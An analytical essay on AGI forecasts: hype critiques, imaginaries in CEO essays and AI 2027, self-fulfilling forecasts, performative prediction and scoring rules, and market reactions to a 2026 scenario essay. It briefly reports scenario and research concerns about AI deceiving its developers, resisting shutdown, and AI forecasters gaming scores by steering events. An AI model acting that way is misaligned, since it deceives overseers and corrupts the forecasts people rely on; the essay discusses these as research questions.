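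The advice is sound for anyone who has studied chatbots but not the companies that own them. The theory is weaker as an explanation, because nearly any response to AI can count as support for it. On this account, promoters build the network, critics lend it importance and regulators entrench it. Vertesi and colleagues do not measure how much attention the safety debate takes from the study of ownership, or whether people who worry about extinction care less about monopoly. The two concerns can support each other, since someone who fears powerful AI has an extra reason to ask who controls it. The American voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 were also able to oppose the physical expansion of AI while the arguments about safety and inevitability continued.

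### When a warning may be correct

A warning can benefit AI companies and still be true, just as smoke alarm makers profit from fear of a real danger. Who gains from a warning is evidence of the speaker's motives, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Criti-hype is a fault only when the critic has accepted a claim, such as that software can replace lawyers, without good evidence.

A forecaster's motives do give a reason to look for independent evidence. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI developers, which could burden OpenAI's smaller rivals. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, uses its forecasts to argue for a pause, which would cost the leading companies a great deal. A warning is harder to explain as promotion when it is used to argue against the industry's interests, although someone willing to make sacrifices for a belief can still be mistaken.

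Someone raising a genuine alarm should say what could happen, how likely it is and what evidence would lower the estimate. "AI could destroy us" meets none of these conditions. Others can examine the claim that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and that claim is not hype if the evidence supports the figure, even though the catastrophe will probably not occur. Researchers can't test a forecast of extinction by waiting for the outcome, but they can test the steps that would lead to it, such as whether AI speeds up AI research or resists being shut down.

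*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* notes that most scholars think people can distinguish hype from substance only in hindsight. It argues that industry analysts can do better by comparing promises and judging which are more plausible, even when they cannot verify any of them. People can judge warnings in a similar way by testing the intermediate steps in each one.

H. G. Wells imagined a war fought with atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and according to Audétat, the novel encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that others must build the bomb before Nazi Germany did. A critic at the time could reasonably have complained that Wells had no evidence that such a weapon was possible, and that a frightening story would only encourage people to build one. The United States went on to drop two atomic bombs on Japan in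 1945.

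## Pictures of AGI built into forecasting scenarios

Wells's novel described a weapon and also how people would live with atomic energy, through a ruinous war followed by a world government. Forecasts of AGI can include similar pictures of society. A date for AGI doesn't specify who builds it, who objects or what would count as a good outcome, but anyone who writes a scenario around that date has to decide these things.

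### Imaginaries and vanguard visions

The STS scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials pictured the atom as a dangerous force that a responsible state had to contain, while South Korean officials pictured it as a means of national development. Jasanoff's later definition, which *The Stories We Govern By* adopts, covers "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. Institutions must therefore support the vision, for example with budgets and laws. Scholars now apply the term to feared futures as well.

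In 2015, the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner described an earlier stage, the "vanguard vision". A vanguard is a small group that claims to know where a technology is heading and works towards that future before the public has accepted it. If ministries and companies take up the vision, it may become an imaginary.

An imaginary differs from a forecast, which one person can make and which can prove wrong on a particular date. "South Korea will have 30 reactors by 2035" is a forecast. The belief that a modern Korea must master nuclear technology is part of an imaginary, and a missed target would not refute it. An imaginary is also narrower than an ideology, which covers politics in general, so people with opposed ideologies can share one. A socialist and a libertarian may both expect machines to end work but disagree about who should own them. Finally, an imaginary differs from a story, which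 has characters and events and which nobody has to believe, including its author. A novel about robots contributes to an imaginary only if people start to plan around the future it depicts.

### Two essays by chief executives

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett looks for an imaginary in the making in two essays from the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about 1,000 words and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about 10,000. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text includes, omits and implies through its wording. He found four rhetorical moves in both essays:

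- Self-exemption: the writer rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", but goes on to imagine AI doubling the human lifespan.
- Teleological naturalization: the writer presents AGI as the next step in history rather than the result of decisions. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
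- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer admits a risk and at once explains why it should not stop progress. Altman expects jobs to change but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- Implicit indispensability: the writer describes a future that only companies like his own could deliver, without mentioning their commercial interests. Amodei names Anthropic just twice.

Barkett argues that rivals with different personalities and attitudes to risk had reasons to write differently, so the similarity between their essays must come at least partly from their companies' position. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. Two essays are too few to separate these explanations. The writers were also not fully independent of each other, since Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020 and published his essay a few weeks after Altman's.

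Barkett also considers whether self-exemption is just ordinary hedging. His test is whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow it, and he thinks Amodei's opening caveats fail. Amodei does better in a later passage, where he lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent AI, including the speed of the physical world and constraints from humans. His main guess is that 50 to 100 years of biological progress will happen in five to ten years, which is still an enormous claim but would have been larger without the limits. Altman's essay is the more prophetic of the two, but it still makes the outcome depend on a decision. He warns that if people do not build enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that they fight wars over.

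Barkett had no evidence about readers, so he describes the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary and leaves open whether they succeeded.

### Determinism among the critics

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares one manifesto from each of three camps, including critics of the industry. The manifestos come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised communities. For each text, the paper examines what future its writers hope for or fear, whose values they favour, what role they give to science, and how much influence they think people have.

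They found determinism in all three texts. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments create a global "off switch", Andreessen expects abundance if regulators keep out of the way, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. But these predictions are all conditional, so none is strictly deterministic. The texts share a narrower fault in that each recognises only one decisive choice and one group fit to make it: governments for MIRI, entrepreneurs for Andreessen and communities for DAIR.

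Oldenburg and Papyshev chose manifestos, which are meant to be bold, and a single text cannot represent a whole camp. They also cite a larger study by Onur Bakiner, who read 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act and found several competing imaginaries. They see determinism in policy too, for example in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a regulatory threshold and so treated a model's size as a measure of its danger. They say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, so their study cannot show that the manifestos influenced the order.

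### The argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its main example comes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about the effect of data centres on the climate. As AI Now presents it, his reasoning was:

1. People are not organised in a way that lets them solve climate change.
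2. In the long run, AGI has the best chance of solving it.
3. Companies should therefore build more data centres, despite their emissions.

The same argument can be made about cancer or poverty instead of climate change, so it gives AGI priority over almost every other goal. AI Now objects that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to show how those fixes would work. It adds that the argument hides the political side of climate change, such as international cooperation and finding homes for climate refugees.

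Schmidt could still be right. Suppose new data centres emit an extra billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and give the world a 10% chance of an AI that later prevents 20 billion tonnes. The expected saving is two billion tonnes, which is more than the data centres emit. If the chance is only 2%, the expected saving falls to 0.4 billion tonnes, which is less than they emit. AI Now's essay has no sample of speeches or decisions, so it shows that powerful people use the argument but not how often it succeeds.

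### What two scenarios take for granted

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that extended trends in compute and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a more detailed story, month by month until late 2028 and then more briefly to 2030 and beyond. In it, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, Agent-1 to Agent-5, while a Chinese company, DeepCent, tries to catch up. The two works give similar answers to questions that a date for AGI leaves open.

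| | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenBrain, the President and his advisers, and later a joint committee | AI companies, then the US national security establishment |
| Main conflict | The United States against China | The "free world" against the Chinese Communist Party |
| The public | Dislikes AI and protests, usually without effect | Plays little part |
| Workers | Lose their jobs and accept compensation | Appear mainly as people whom AI can replace |
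| Other countries | Lose influence | Join an American-led coalition |
| Success | People keep control of AI and the United States comes out ahead | The United States gets there first and keeps control of what it builds |

Some of these answers come with reasons. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter of *Situational Awareness* to the race with China, and in the summary on his website, For Our Posterity, he warns that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He gives far less attention to whether voters would agree to the project.

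A footnote in *AI 2027* explains that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. In January 2027, the only people who know what Agent-2 can do are about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials and Chinese spies. The scenario mentions the Middle East, Africa and South America together in one sentence, about their "growing irrelevance". Taiwan supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips, but its government makes no decisions in the scenario. One of the few successful protests is by OpenBrain's employees, who stop the White House from replacing their chief executive.

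Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* closely fits Hilgartner's idea of a vanguard vision. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his estimate that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" realised what was coming. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gave him a financial interest in the vision, though it also suggests that he believed it. *AI 2027* fits less well, because its authors mostly describe a future they fear and especially welcome scenarios from people who disagree with them.

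### *AI 2027* with effective opposition

Many Americans in *AI 2027* oppose AI. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington, and by July 2027, 60% of the public disapproves of OpenBrain. The government offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on the AI race. The scenario has no equivalent of the local votes against data centres in November 2026.

Suppose instead that the protests work. At the start of March 2027, Congress forbids companies to use AI in their own AI research until outside inspectors approve it, and the inspectors withhold approval. In the original story, Agent-3 arrives that month and makes algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. This multiplier rises to 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September, when Agent-4 arrives. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms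 and half from more compute. If algorithms improve *m* times as fast and compute grows at its usual rate, overall progress is (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as usual. If each multiplier holds until the next one, the six months from March to August contain

3 × 2.5 + 2 × 5.5 + 1 × 13 = 31.5

months of ordinary progress. Without AI's help, OpenBrain would therefore reach Agent-4 in the autumn of 2029, about two years late.

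Much of the later plot then can't happen. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers, the public is furious, and the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain. The story's two endings diverge at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. Under the new law there is no Agent-4, so neither ending can begin. The technical claims could still hold, because if a system trained like Agent-4 would deceive its developers in 2027, it would probably do so in 2029 too.

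China is the biggest difficulty for this version. Its spies steal Agent-2 in February, American law does not bind DeepCent, and by August DeepCent's AIs are speeding up its research tenfold. DeepCent would soon overtake OpenBrain, and Congress might repeal the law in alarm. But the Chinese government in *AI 2027* wants an agreement. Its approaches to American diplomats fail in August, and in one ending it offers major concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President that the country should not stop while it is winning. Voters who could push a law through Congress might also be able to push the President into talks, so the race might not continue if the public had that much influence.

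### Replies from scenario writers

A scenario has to hold some assumptions fixed. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that much of their project's value would have been lost if they had merely said that a superintelligence would find some way to win. They also explored many other branches and invited readers to write their own. The value of specifics is a good reason to describe one future in detail, but it does not explain why they varied some assumptions and kept others.

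They can also point to their two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of "immense public pressure", and people survive. Jedlička complains about scenarios in which nobody fights back effectively, but that does not apply to the second ending. Even there, the public can only influence the ten people who vote, and the race soon resumes. By April 2028, some safety researchers are begging for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Both endings still include the race, American dominance and a population that lives largely on a basic income.

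The AI Futures Project has since varied the race in its scenarios as well. In its *AI 2040*, the two governments cooperate. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, on a report that urges the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown".

A shared picture can also be accurate. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so forecasters who picture a race may be describing government policy. A picture that is broadly right can still be wrong in some details. The scenario's incorrect prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, for example, fits the idea of a centralised rival.

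### Testing whether a picture changes a forecast

Barkett, Oldenburg and Papyshev, and AI Now studied texts and did not ask forecasters for probabilities. In an experiment, researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same data about AI, then ask one group to read *AI 2027* and the other to read a version in which the opposition succeeds. Each forecaster would then estimate the chance of a US-China treaty, and the chance of AGI by 2032 with and without the treaty.

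Suppose both groups give AGI a 60% chance without a treaty and a 10% chance with one. Readers of the original give the treaty a 5% chance, and readers of the altered version give it 25%. Their overall probabilities of AGI by 2032 are then

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 57.5%

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 47.5%

If both versions explained events equally well, the ten-point difference would be evidence that the picture of AGI had changed the forecast. The forecasters would still agree about the technology, so asking them only for a date could not reveal the cause of the difference.

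When forecasters write their own scenarios, dated drafts could help show whether the story influenced the numbers. If they raised a growth rate because the plot needed an earlier date, the drafts would show the story changing before the rate. The forecasts published with *AI 2027* do depend on the story in one respect, since their estimates of how fast AI improves after the superhuman coder assume that the coder arrives in March 2027. They state this assumption and say that a later arrival would also lengthen the stages that follow, so readers can allow for it.

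Past errors could also help show whether a picture of AGI biases forecasts. For example, forecasters who picture a race might repeatedly overestimate Chinese centralisation and underestimate local opposition, but make no such one-sided errors on technical questions. The one wrong forecast about China's AI projects is not enough to establish this pattern.

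## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

People's ideas about the future can influence a forecast, and publishing the forecast can influence what happens. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. A self-fulfilling forecast need not come true. For example, if publishing a forecast of AGI by 2030 raises the chance of it from 10% to 20%, the forecast is self-fulfilling, even though AGI by 2030 remains unlikely.

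### Bank runs and speech acts

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of a bank run. A sound bank has lent out most of its depositors' money. If a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it cannot recover its loans fast enough to pay them. Even a depositor who knows the rumour is false has a reason to withdraw, because other people's withdrawals could use up the money. Merton reserved the phrase for beliefs that were initially false. AI forecasts may be partly right from the start, so the broader definition suits them better.

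In 1956 the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave a radio talk about utterances that do something instead of reporting it. As MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity*, one of his examples was a groom's "I do", which is part of getting married rather than a description of it. Austin called such utterances "performative" and noted that they can misfire, for example if the groom already has a wife. In the 1990s the French sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea to economics, which he thought helped create markets as well as describe them.

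The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that this extension confuses doing something by saying it with causing it. To say "I promise" is to promise, whereas a theory changes a market only if people learn about it, find it persuasive and act on it, which is ordinary cause and effect. AI forecasts work the same way, since announcing that AGI will arrive in 2030 does not build anything. Anyone who claims that a forecast changed the outcome therefore has to show what its readers did. The LEAP survey does contain one performative act in Austin's sense. The answer to its AGI question depends on whether most of the panel agree that AGI exists, so their vote would itself settle the question.

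### MacKenzie's four grades

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of financial models, distinguishes four grades of performativity:

- Generic: people such as traders and regulators use the model.
- Effective: their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
- Barnesian: their use of it makes events more like the model's description of them.
- Counterperformativity: their use of it makes events less like the model's description.

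The Barnesian grade is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied beliefs that validate themselves, such as the shared belief that certain pieces of paper are money. MacKenzie prefers the term to Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy" partly because Merton's phrase suggests a false or arbitrary belief, and partly because a model can have effects even if nobody believes it. Once programmers have built a formula into trading software, it influences prices even if the traders doubt it or have never heard of it.

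The fact that people use a theory is weak evidence that it has changed what it describes. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, suggests that the weakest kind of performativity may be too easy to satisfy to be interesting, because people produce markets by acting together, and their ideas are bound to play some part. Economists helped to design American auctions of radio frequencies, for example, but *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) concludes that the auctions did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way.

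In *Pomo Periscope VI*, Foss (2006) complains that the fourth grade, counterperformativity, is a convenient excuse. If a model's predictions come true, scholars can say that its use made them true, and if they fail, scholars can call the failure counterperformativity. MacKenzie and Bamford's definition addresses this complaint in principle, because it covers only cases in which using the model undermined its assumptions. Scholars still have to find evidence that this happened in each case.

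### Option prices

An option is the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a set price by a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for option prices, and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published closely related work. They reasoned that a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by continually adjusting a mixture of the share and borrowed or lent money. The option should cost the same as the mixture, or traders could profit from the difference at almost no risk.

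The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year, and its traders began using the formula to look for options that were too cheap or too expensive. MacKenzie argues their trading moved prices towards those the model predicted, which is Barnesian performativity. He does not think every formula would have had this effect. Suppose the mixture costs $10 and a mistaken formula values the option at $5. Anyone who notices can buy the option for $5 from traders who trust the formula, sell the mixture for $10 and keep the difference. Those traders lose money until they abandon the formula.

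The model's good fit with option prices ended on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, a drop that the model's assumptions made almost impossible. In a newspaper article reposted by Today in the Markets, MacKenzie writes that the model had probably made the fall worse. Fund managers used it for "portfolio insurance", a strategy that limited their losses by selling more share-index futures as prices fell. This was sensible when few of them did it, but when many sold at once they pushed prices down and had to sell again. If MacKenzie is right, this was counterperformativity, because using the model made prices fit its assumptions less well. Before the crash, tests by the economist Mark Rubinstein had shown that option prices followed the model's pattern. When he repeated them afterwards, he found a "volatility skew", meaning that options protecting against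 large falls cost more than the model implied.

Mixon (2009) casts some doubt on how much the model changed option prices. He compared nineteenth-century option prices with modern ones and found the same patterns in both, including the skew. Prices moved much closer to the model's overall level, but the main change appeared as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so the exchange may explain much of it. His comparison does not rule out a temporary effect between 1973 and 1987, and MacKenzie himself thinks the Barnesian phase has passed.

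### The grades applied to an AI timeline

Suppose a timeline model gives 2030 as its median date for AGI, and an electricity company copies the date into its planning spreadsheet. Using the forecast in this way is generic performativity. If the company would have built the same power stations anyway, the forecast has no effect. If the company orders turbines earlier because of the forecast, the performativity is effective, and if the extra electricity brings AGI forward from 2033 to 2030, the performativity is Barnesian. If the forecast instead alarms legislators, who limit the size of training runs and delay AGI until 2036, the result is counterperformativity.

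Researchers would find it much harder to identify the grade of performativity for AGI forecasts than for option pricing. Rubinstein could compare the model with thousands of transactions from before and after the crash. AGI will arrive at most once, and nobody will observe when it would have arrived without the forecast.

Conditional forecasts make grading even harder. The AI Futures Project's November forecast no longer applies if it leads governments to order a pause. But if it leads companies to hurry, its condition still holds, and the forecast may help bring about what it predicts.

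### Public forecasts that allow for their own effects

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce accurate economic forecasts, because people would react to an authoritative forecast and change the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, and Herbert Simon concluded at about the same time, that a forecaster can take the reaction into account and publish a number that will be correct once people have responded to it (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

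Let *p* be the published probability of an event and *q* its probability after people react. The forecast is correct if *q* equals *p*, and such a value is called a fixed point. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with *p* along the bottom and *q* up the side. The diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. The curve showing people's reaction starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. At least one public forecast is therefore correct, but the forecaster has to know how people would react in order to find it.

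Suppose the event is AGI by 2035, and publicity makes companies build faster:

q = 0.3 + 0.4p

A forecast of 30% leads to a probability of 42%, so it is too low. The fixed point is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Now suppose instead that publicity provokes restraint:

q = 0.8 − 0.6p

The fixed point is 0.8/1.6, which is also 50%. In both cases a forecaster who publishes 50% is correct, and over many similar questions about half of the events would happen. So we cannot tell from good calibration whether a forecast hastens AGI or delays it.

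The formula alone is not enough to work out how much a forecast changed the probability, because that also depends on what the probability would have been without a forecast. If publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing a forecast of zero, the probability without a forecast is 30% in the first case and 80% in the second. Publishing 50% therefore raises it by 20 points in the first case and lowers it by 30 in the second. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a different model, in which the original probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. The first formula fits this model if the original probability was 50% and moves 40% of the way. An honest forecast of 50% then changes nothing, but a dishonest forecast would shift the probability.

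Some reactions to a forecast have several fixed points, so more than one forecast would be correct if published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. In their example, readers react in such a way that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. The newspaper could honestly publish any of the three, yet its choice largely determines whether the bank survives. A forecaster of AGI could be in the same position if a low forecast reassured investors that they could wait and a high one started a race.

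Other reactions have no fixed point because they change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government will restrict AI development if the published chance of AGI reaches 50%. The true chance is 80% if the forecast is below 50%, and 20% if it is 50% or higher. A forecast of 49% is therefore far too low, and one of 50% is far too high. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can still be calibrated if they randomise. In this example, they would publish 49% about half the time and 50% the rest. Over many such questions, about half of the events would happen, so someone who checked the two forecasts together would find nothing wrong. Someone who checked them separately would find that the events happened 80% of the time after the lower forecast and 20% after the higher one. Perdomo's method learns from many repeated outcomes,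 so it is suitable for predicting pupils' exam results but not a single event such as AGI.

### When a dishonest forecast scores better

Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. When a forecast cannot influence the event, forecasters get the best expected score by publishing the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper". If the forecast affects the event, forecasters may get a better expected score by publishing a probability they don't believe.

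Suppose the reaction is

q = 0.1 + 0.5p

The fixed point is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The forecaster's expected Brier loss is

L = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.3p

An honest forecast of 20% has an expected loss of 0.16, while a forecast of zero has an expected loss of only 0.10 because it lowers the event's probability to 10%. The forecaster gets a better score by making the event rarer and so easier to predict, but readers who trust the forecast wrongly think the event is impossible.

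The score can also reward exaggeration. If warnings of a disaster lead to precautions, so that q = 0.3 − 0.2p, the honest forecast is 25%. The best-scoring forecast is about 29%, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 24%. The incentive to exaggerate is much worse in the newspaper example. With Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, because publishing it raises the chance of a run to about 95%.

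Oesterheld and colleagues define an honest performative prediction as a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches what the expert believes will happen after it is published. They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always rewards such forecasts, even when people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence and there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, if the reaction is smooth and chosen at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

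For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most the steepness of the reaction multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. The incentive to mislead therefore vanishes at 50%, and in the two examples with that fixed point, the honest forecast also has the best score. Other scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small for yes-or-no questions, but they reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given steepness, which matters for timeline models because they spread probability over many possible years. In simulations with five outcomes and random reactions, the gap averaged 0.10.

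These results apply to an expert who knows how people will react and cares only about the score. A single member of the LEAP panel has almost no influence on its median, so has little to gain by misleading anyone. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that prediction markets' forecasts come close to fixed points if each trader has little weight. A small group with a large audience, such as the AI Futures Project, has more influence. It has no formal score to maximise, but it has a reputation for accuracy to protect. Oesterheld and colleagues worry mainly that highly capable AI systems trained to make forecasts could learn to improve their scores by changing events.

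### Learning and steering

In 2020 Perdomo and three colleagues developed a general theory of performative prediction, which covers machine-learning models whose predictions change the data they learn from. For example, when a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and cause a jam. The theory distinguishes two standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if it predicts at least as well as any alternative under the conditions its own use creates. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged under the conditions its own use would create.

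If publishing a forecast p gives an event the probability q = 0.1 + 0.5p, a forecast of 20% is stable, but a forecast of zero is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no one can tell from the data they produce that another model might do better. A model can reduce its loss by learning (fitting current conditions) or by steering (changing those conditions to make them easier to predict). Perdomo's 2025 paper gives an extreme example in which calibrated forecasts near 50% have an expected loss of about 0.25, while publishing either 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore have the worst score available, and the data will look as if the forecasts had no influence.

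Forecasters who update repeatedly may reach a stable forecast without knowing in advance how people will react. In the same example, a forecaster publishes zero, sees that such events happen 10% of the time, and publishes 10%. The next results are 15% and 17.5%, and the gap to the stable forecast of 20% halves each time. If publishing a higher forecast makes people hold back, as in q = 0.8 − 0.6p, a forecaster who starts at 80% will overshoot the stable forecast of 50%. The next forecasts are 32%, about 61% and about 44%, which alternate between below and above 50% and get closer to it each time.

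Perdomo and his colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which the model should move. For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so updating converges if a one-point change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than one point. The newspaper example breaks this condition near 60%, where a one-point change moves the true probability by about 1.2 points. A newspaper that keeps updating will drift down to 10% if it starts slightly below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts slightly above.

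AI forecasters cannot rely on this process. A navigation app gets new traffic data within minutes, while the response to an AI forecast may include building power stations, which takes years. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but a second forecast of AGI by 2030 will reach readers who have already acted on the first or stopped listening.

### What a self-fulfilling AI forecast requires

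AI forecasts can be self-fulfilling only if people hear them, believe them, have the power to act, and can affect the outcome by acting.

It is easy to show that a forecast had readers, but they may have learned nothing from it. An investor who has watched AI products improve could expect AGI soon without reading a timeline model. The improvement would then explain both the forecast and the investment. Comparing investors who read forecasts with those who do not would not settle whether forecasts influence investment, because people who are already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to read them.

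A forecast can change what people do even if they believe it less firmly than critics usually suppose. The engineers van Lente studied felt obliged to pursue technologies they doubted, in case a rival succeeded. A forecast may therefore only need to seem worth acting on. But AI forecasts vary widely, so an executive who has already decided to build a data centre can pick one that supports the decision. In that case, the forecast helps to justify the project but does not cause it.

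The people who can act on a forecast want different things. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička points to Karl Marx, who predicted conflict between workers and capitalists. Movements inspired by Marx tried to bring about what he had predicted, while his opponents, from social democrats to fascists, drew on ideologies to justify their own causes. A forecast that AI will soon replace most office workers could likewise attract investors who want to profit from the change and help trade unions recruit members to resist it.

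The last requirement, that people who believe the forecast can affect the outcome, is the hardest for a forecast of AGI to meet. Investors who believe the forecast can pay for compute but cannot guarantee what it achieves. A company that spends heavily on a method that does not work will run out of money, much as traders would have lost money by using a mistaken option formula. Delaying AGI may be more dependable, since a government can refuse permission for a data centre. If governments are willing to act, forecasts of AGI may therefore defeat themselves more easily than they fulfil themselves.

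Even if all four requirements hold, different reactions to a forecast may have opposite effects. Suppose a forecast of AGI by 2035 leads to extra investment, which raises the probability of AGI by that date by 15 percentage points, and to new regulation, which lowers it by 20. The forecast is self-defeating overall, but a researcher who studied only the investors would find good evidence that it was self-fulfilling.

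## Do forecasts move investment and data-centre construction?

Suppose a forecasting group publishes an earlier predicted date for AGI on a day with no other relevant news. The next morning, a company that read the forecast raises its construction budget, while a similar company that missed it changes nothing. This would be good evidence that the forecast affected investment, because the increase is measurable, no other news would explain it, and the second company shows what would have happened without the forecast.

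No real case is this clean. The best evidence comes from an electricity market where a demand forecast enters the price through a known formula. Studies of how bond and share prices react to new AI models use good methods but don't examine forecasts. The best-known case, the Citrini essay of February 2026, described a future scenario, but other news came out at the same time. Executives' explanations of their spending are the weakest evidence, because an executive can cite a forecast to defend a decision already made.

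### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, while the people who lose their jobs buy less. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that in the scenario laid-off professionals also stop paying their mortgages, and software companies default because their customers use AI to write their own programs. Citrini gave the scenario no probability and presented it as preparation for an unlikely disaster. According to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, the social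 media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones fell 1.7%. IBM lost 13.2%, its worst day since October 2000. DoorDash, a delivery company named in the essay, lost 6.6%, according to Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*. In *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, Small (2026) linked the essay to the falls at IBM and at several software and security companies.

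Investors had other reasons to sell. On Saturday President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* for the Associated Press, listed this first among the causes of the day's fall. Choe attributed a 9.8% fall at the security company CrowdStrike to a new Anthropic tool that finds flaws in software. On Monday, Anthropic also announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks run on IBM machines. Thomas (2026), in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, attributed IBM's fall to this announcement. Neither journalist mentioned the essay. Investors had also spent weeks selling shares in companies they expected AI to harm. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) describes a similar day on 12 February, when the S&P 500 fell 1.6%.

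IBM's fall is therefore poor evidence that the essay mattered, although people often cite it. DoorDash's fall is better evidence, because neither Anthropic announcement had much to do with food delivery.

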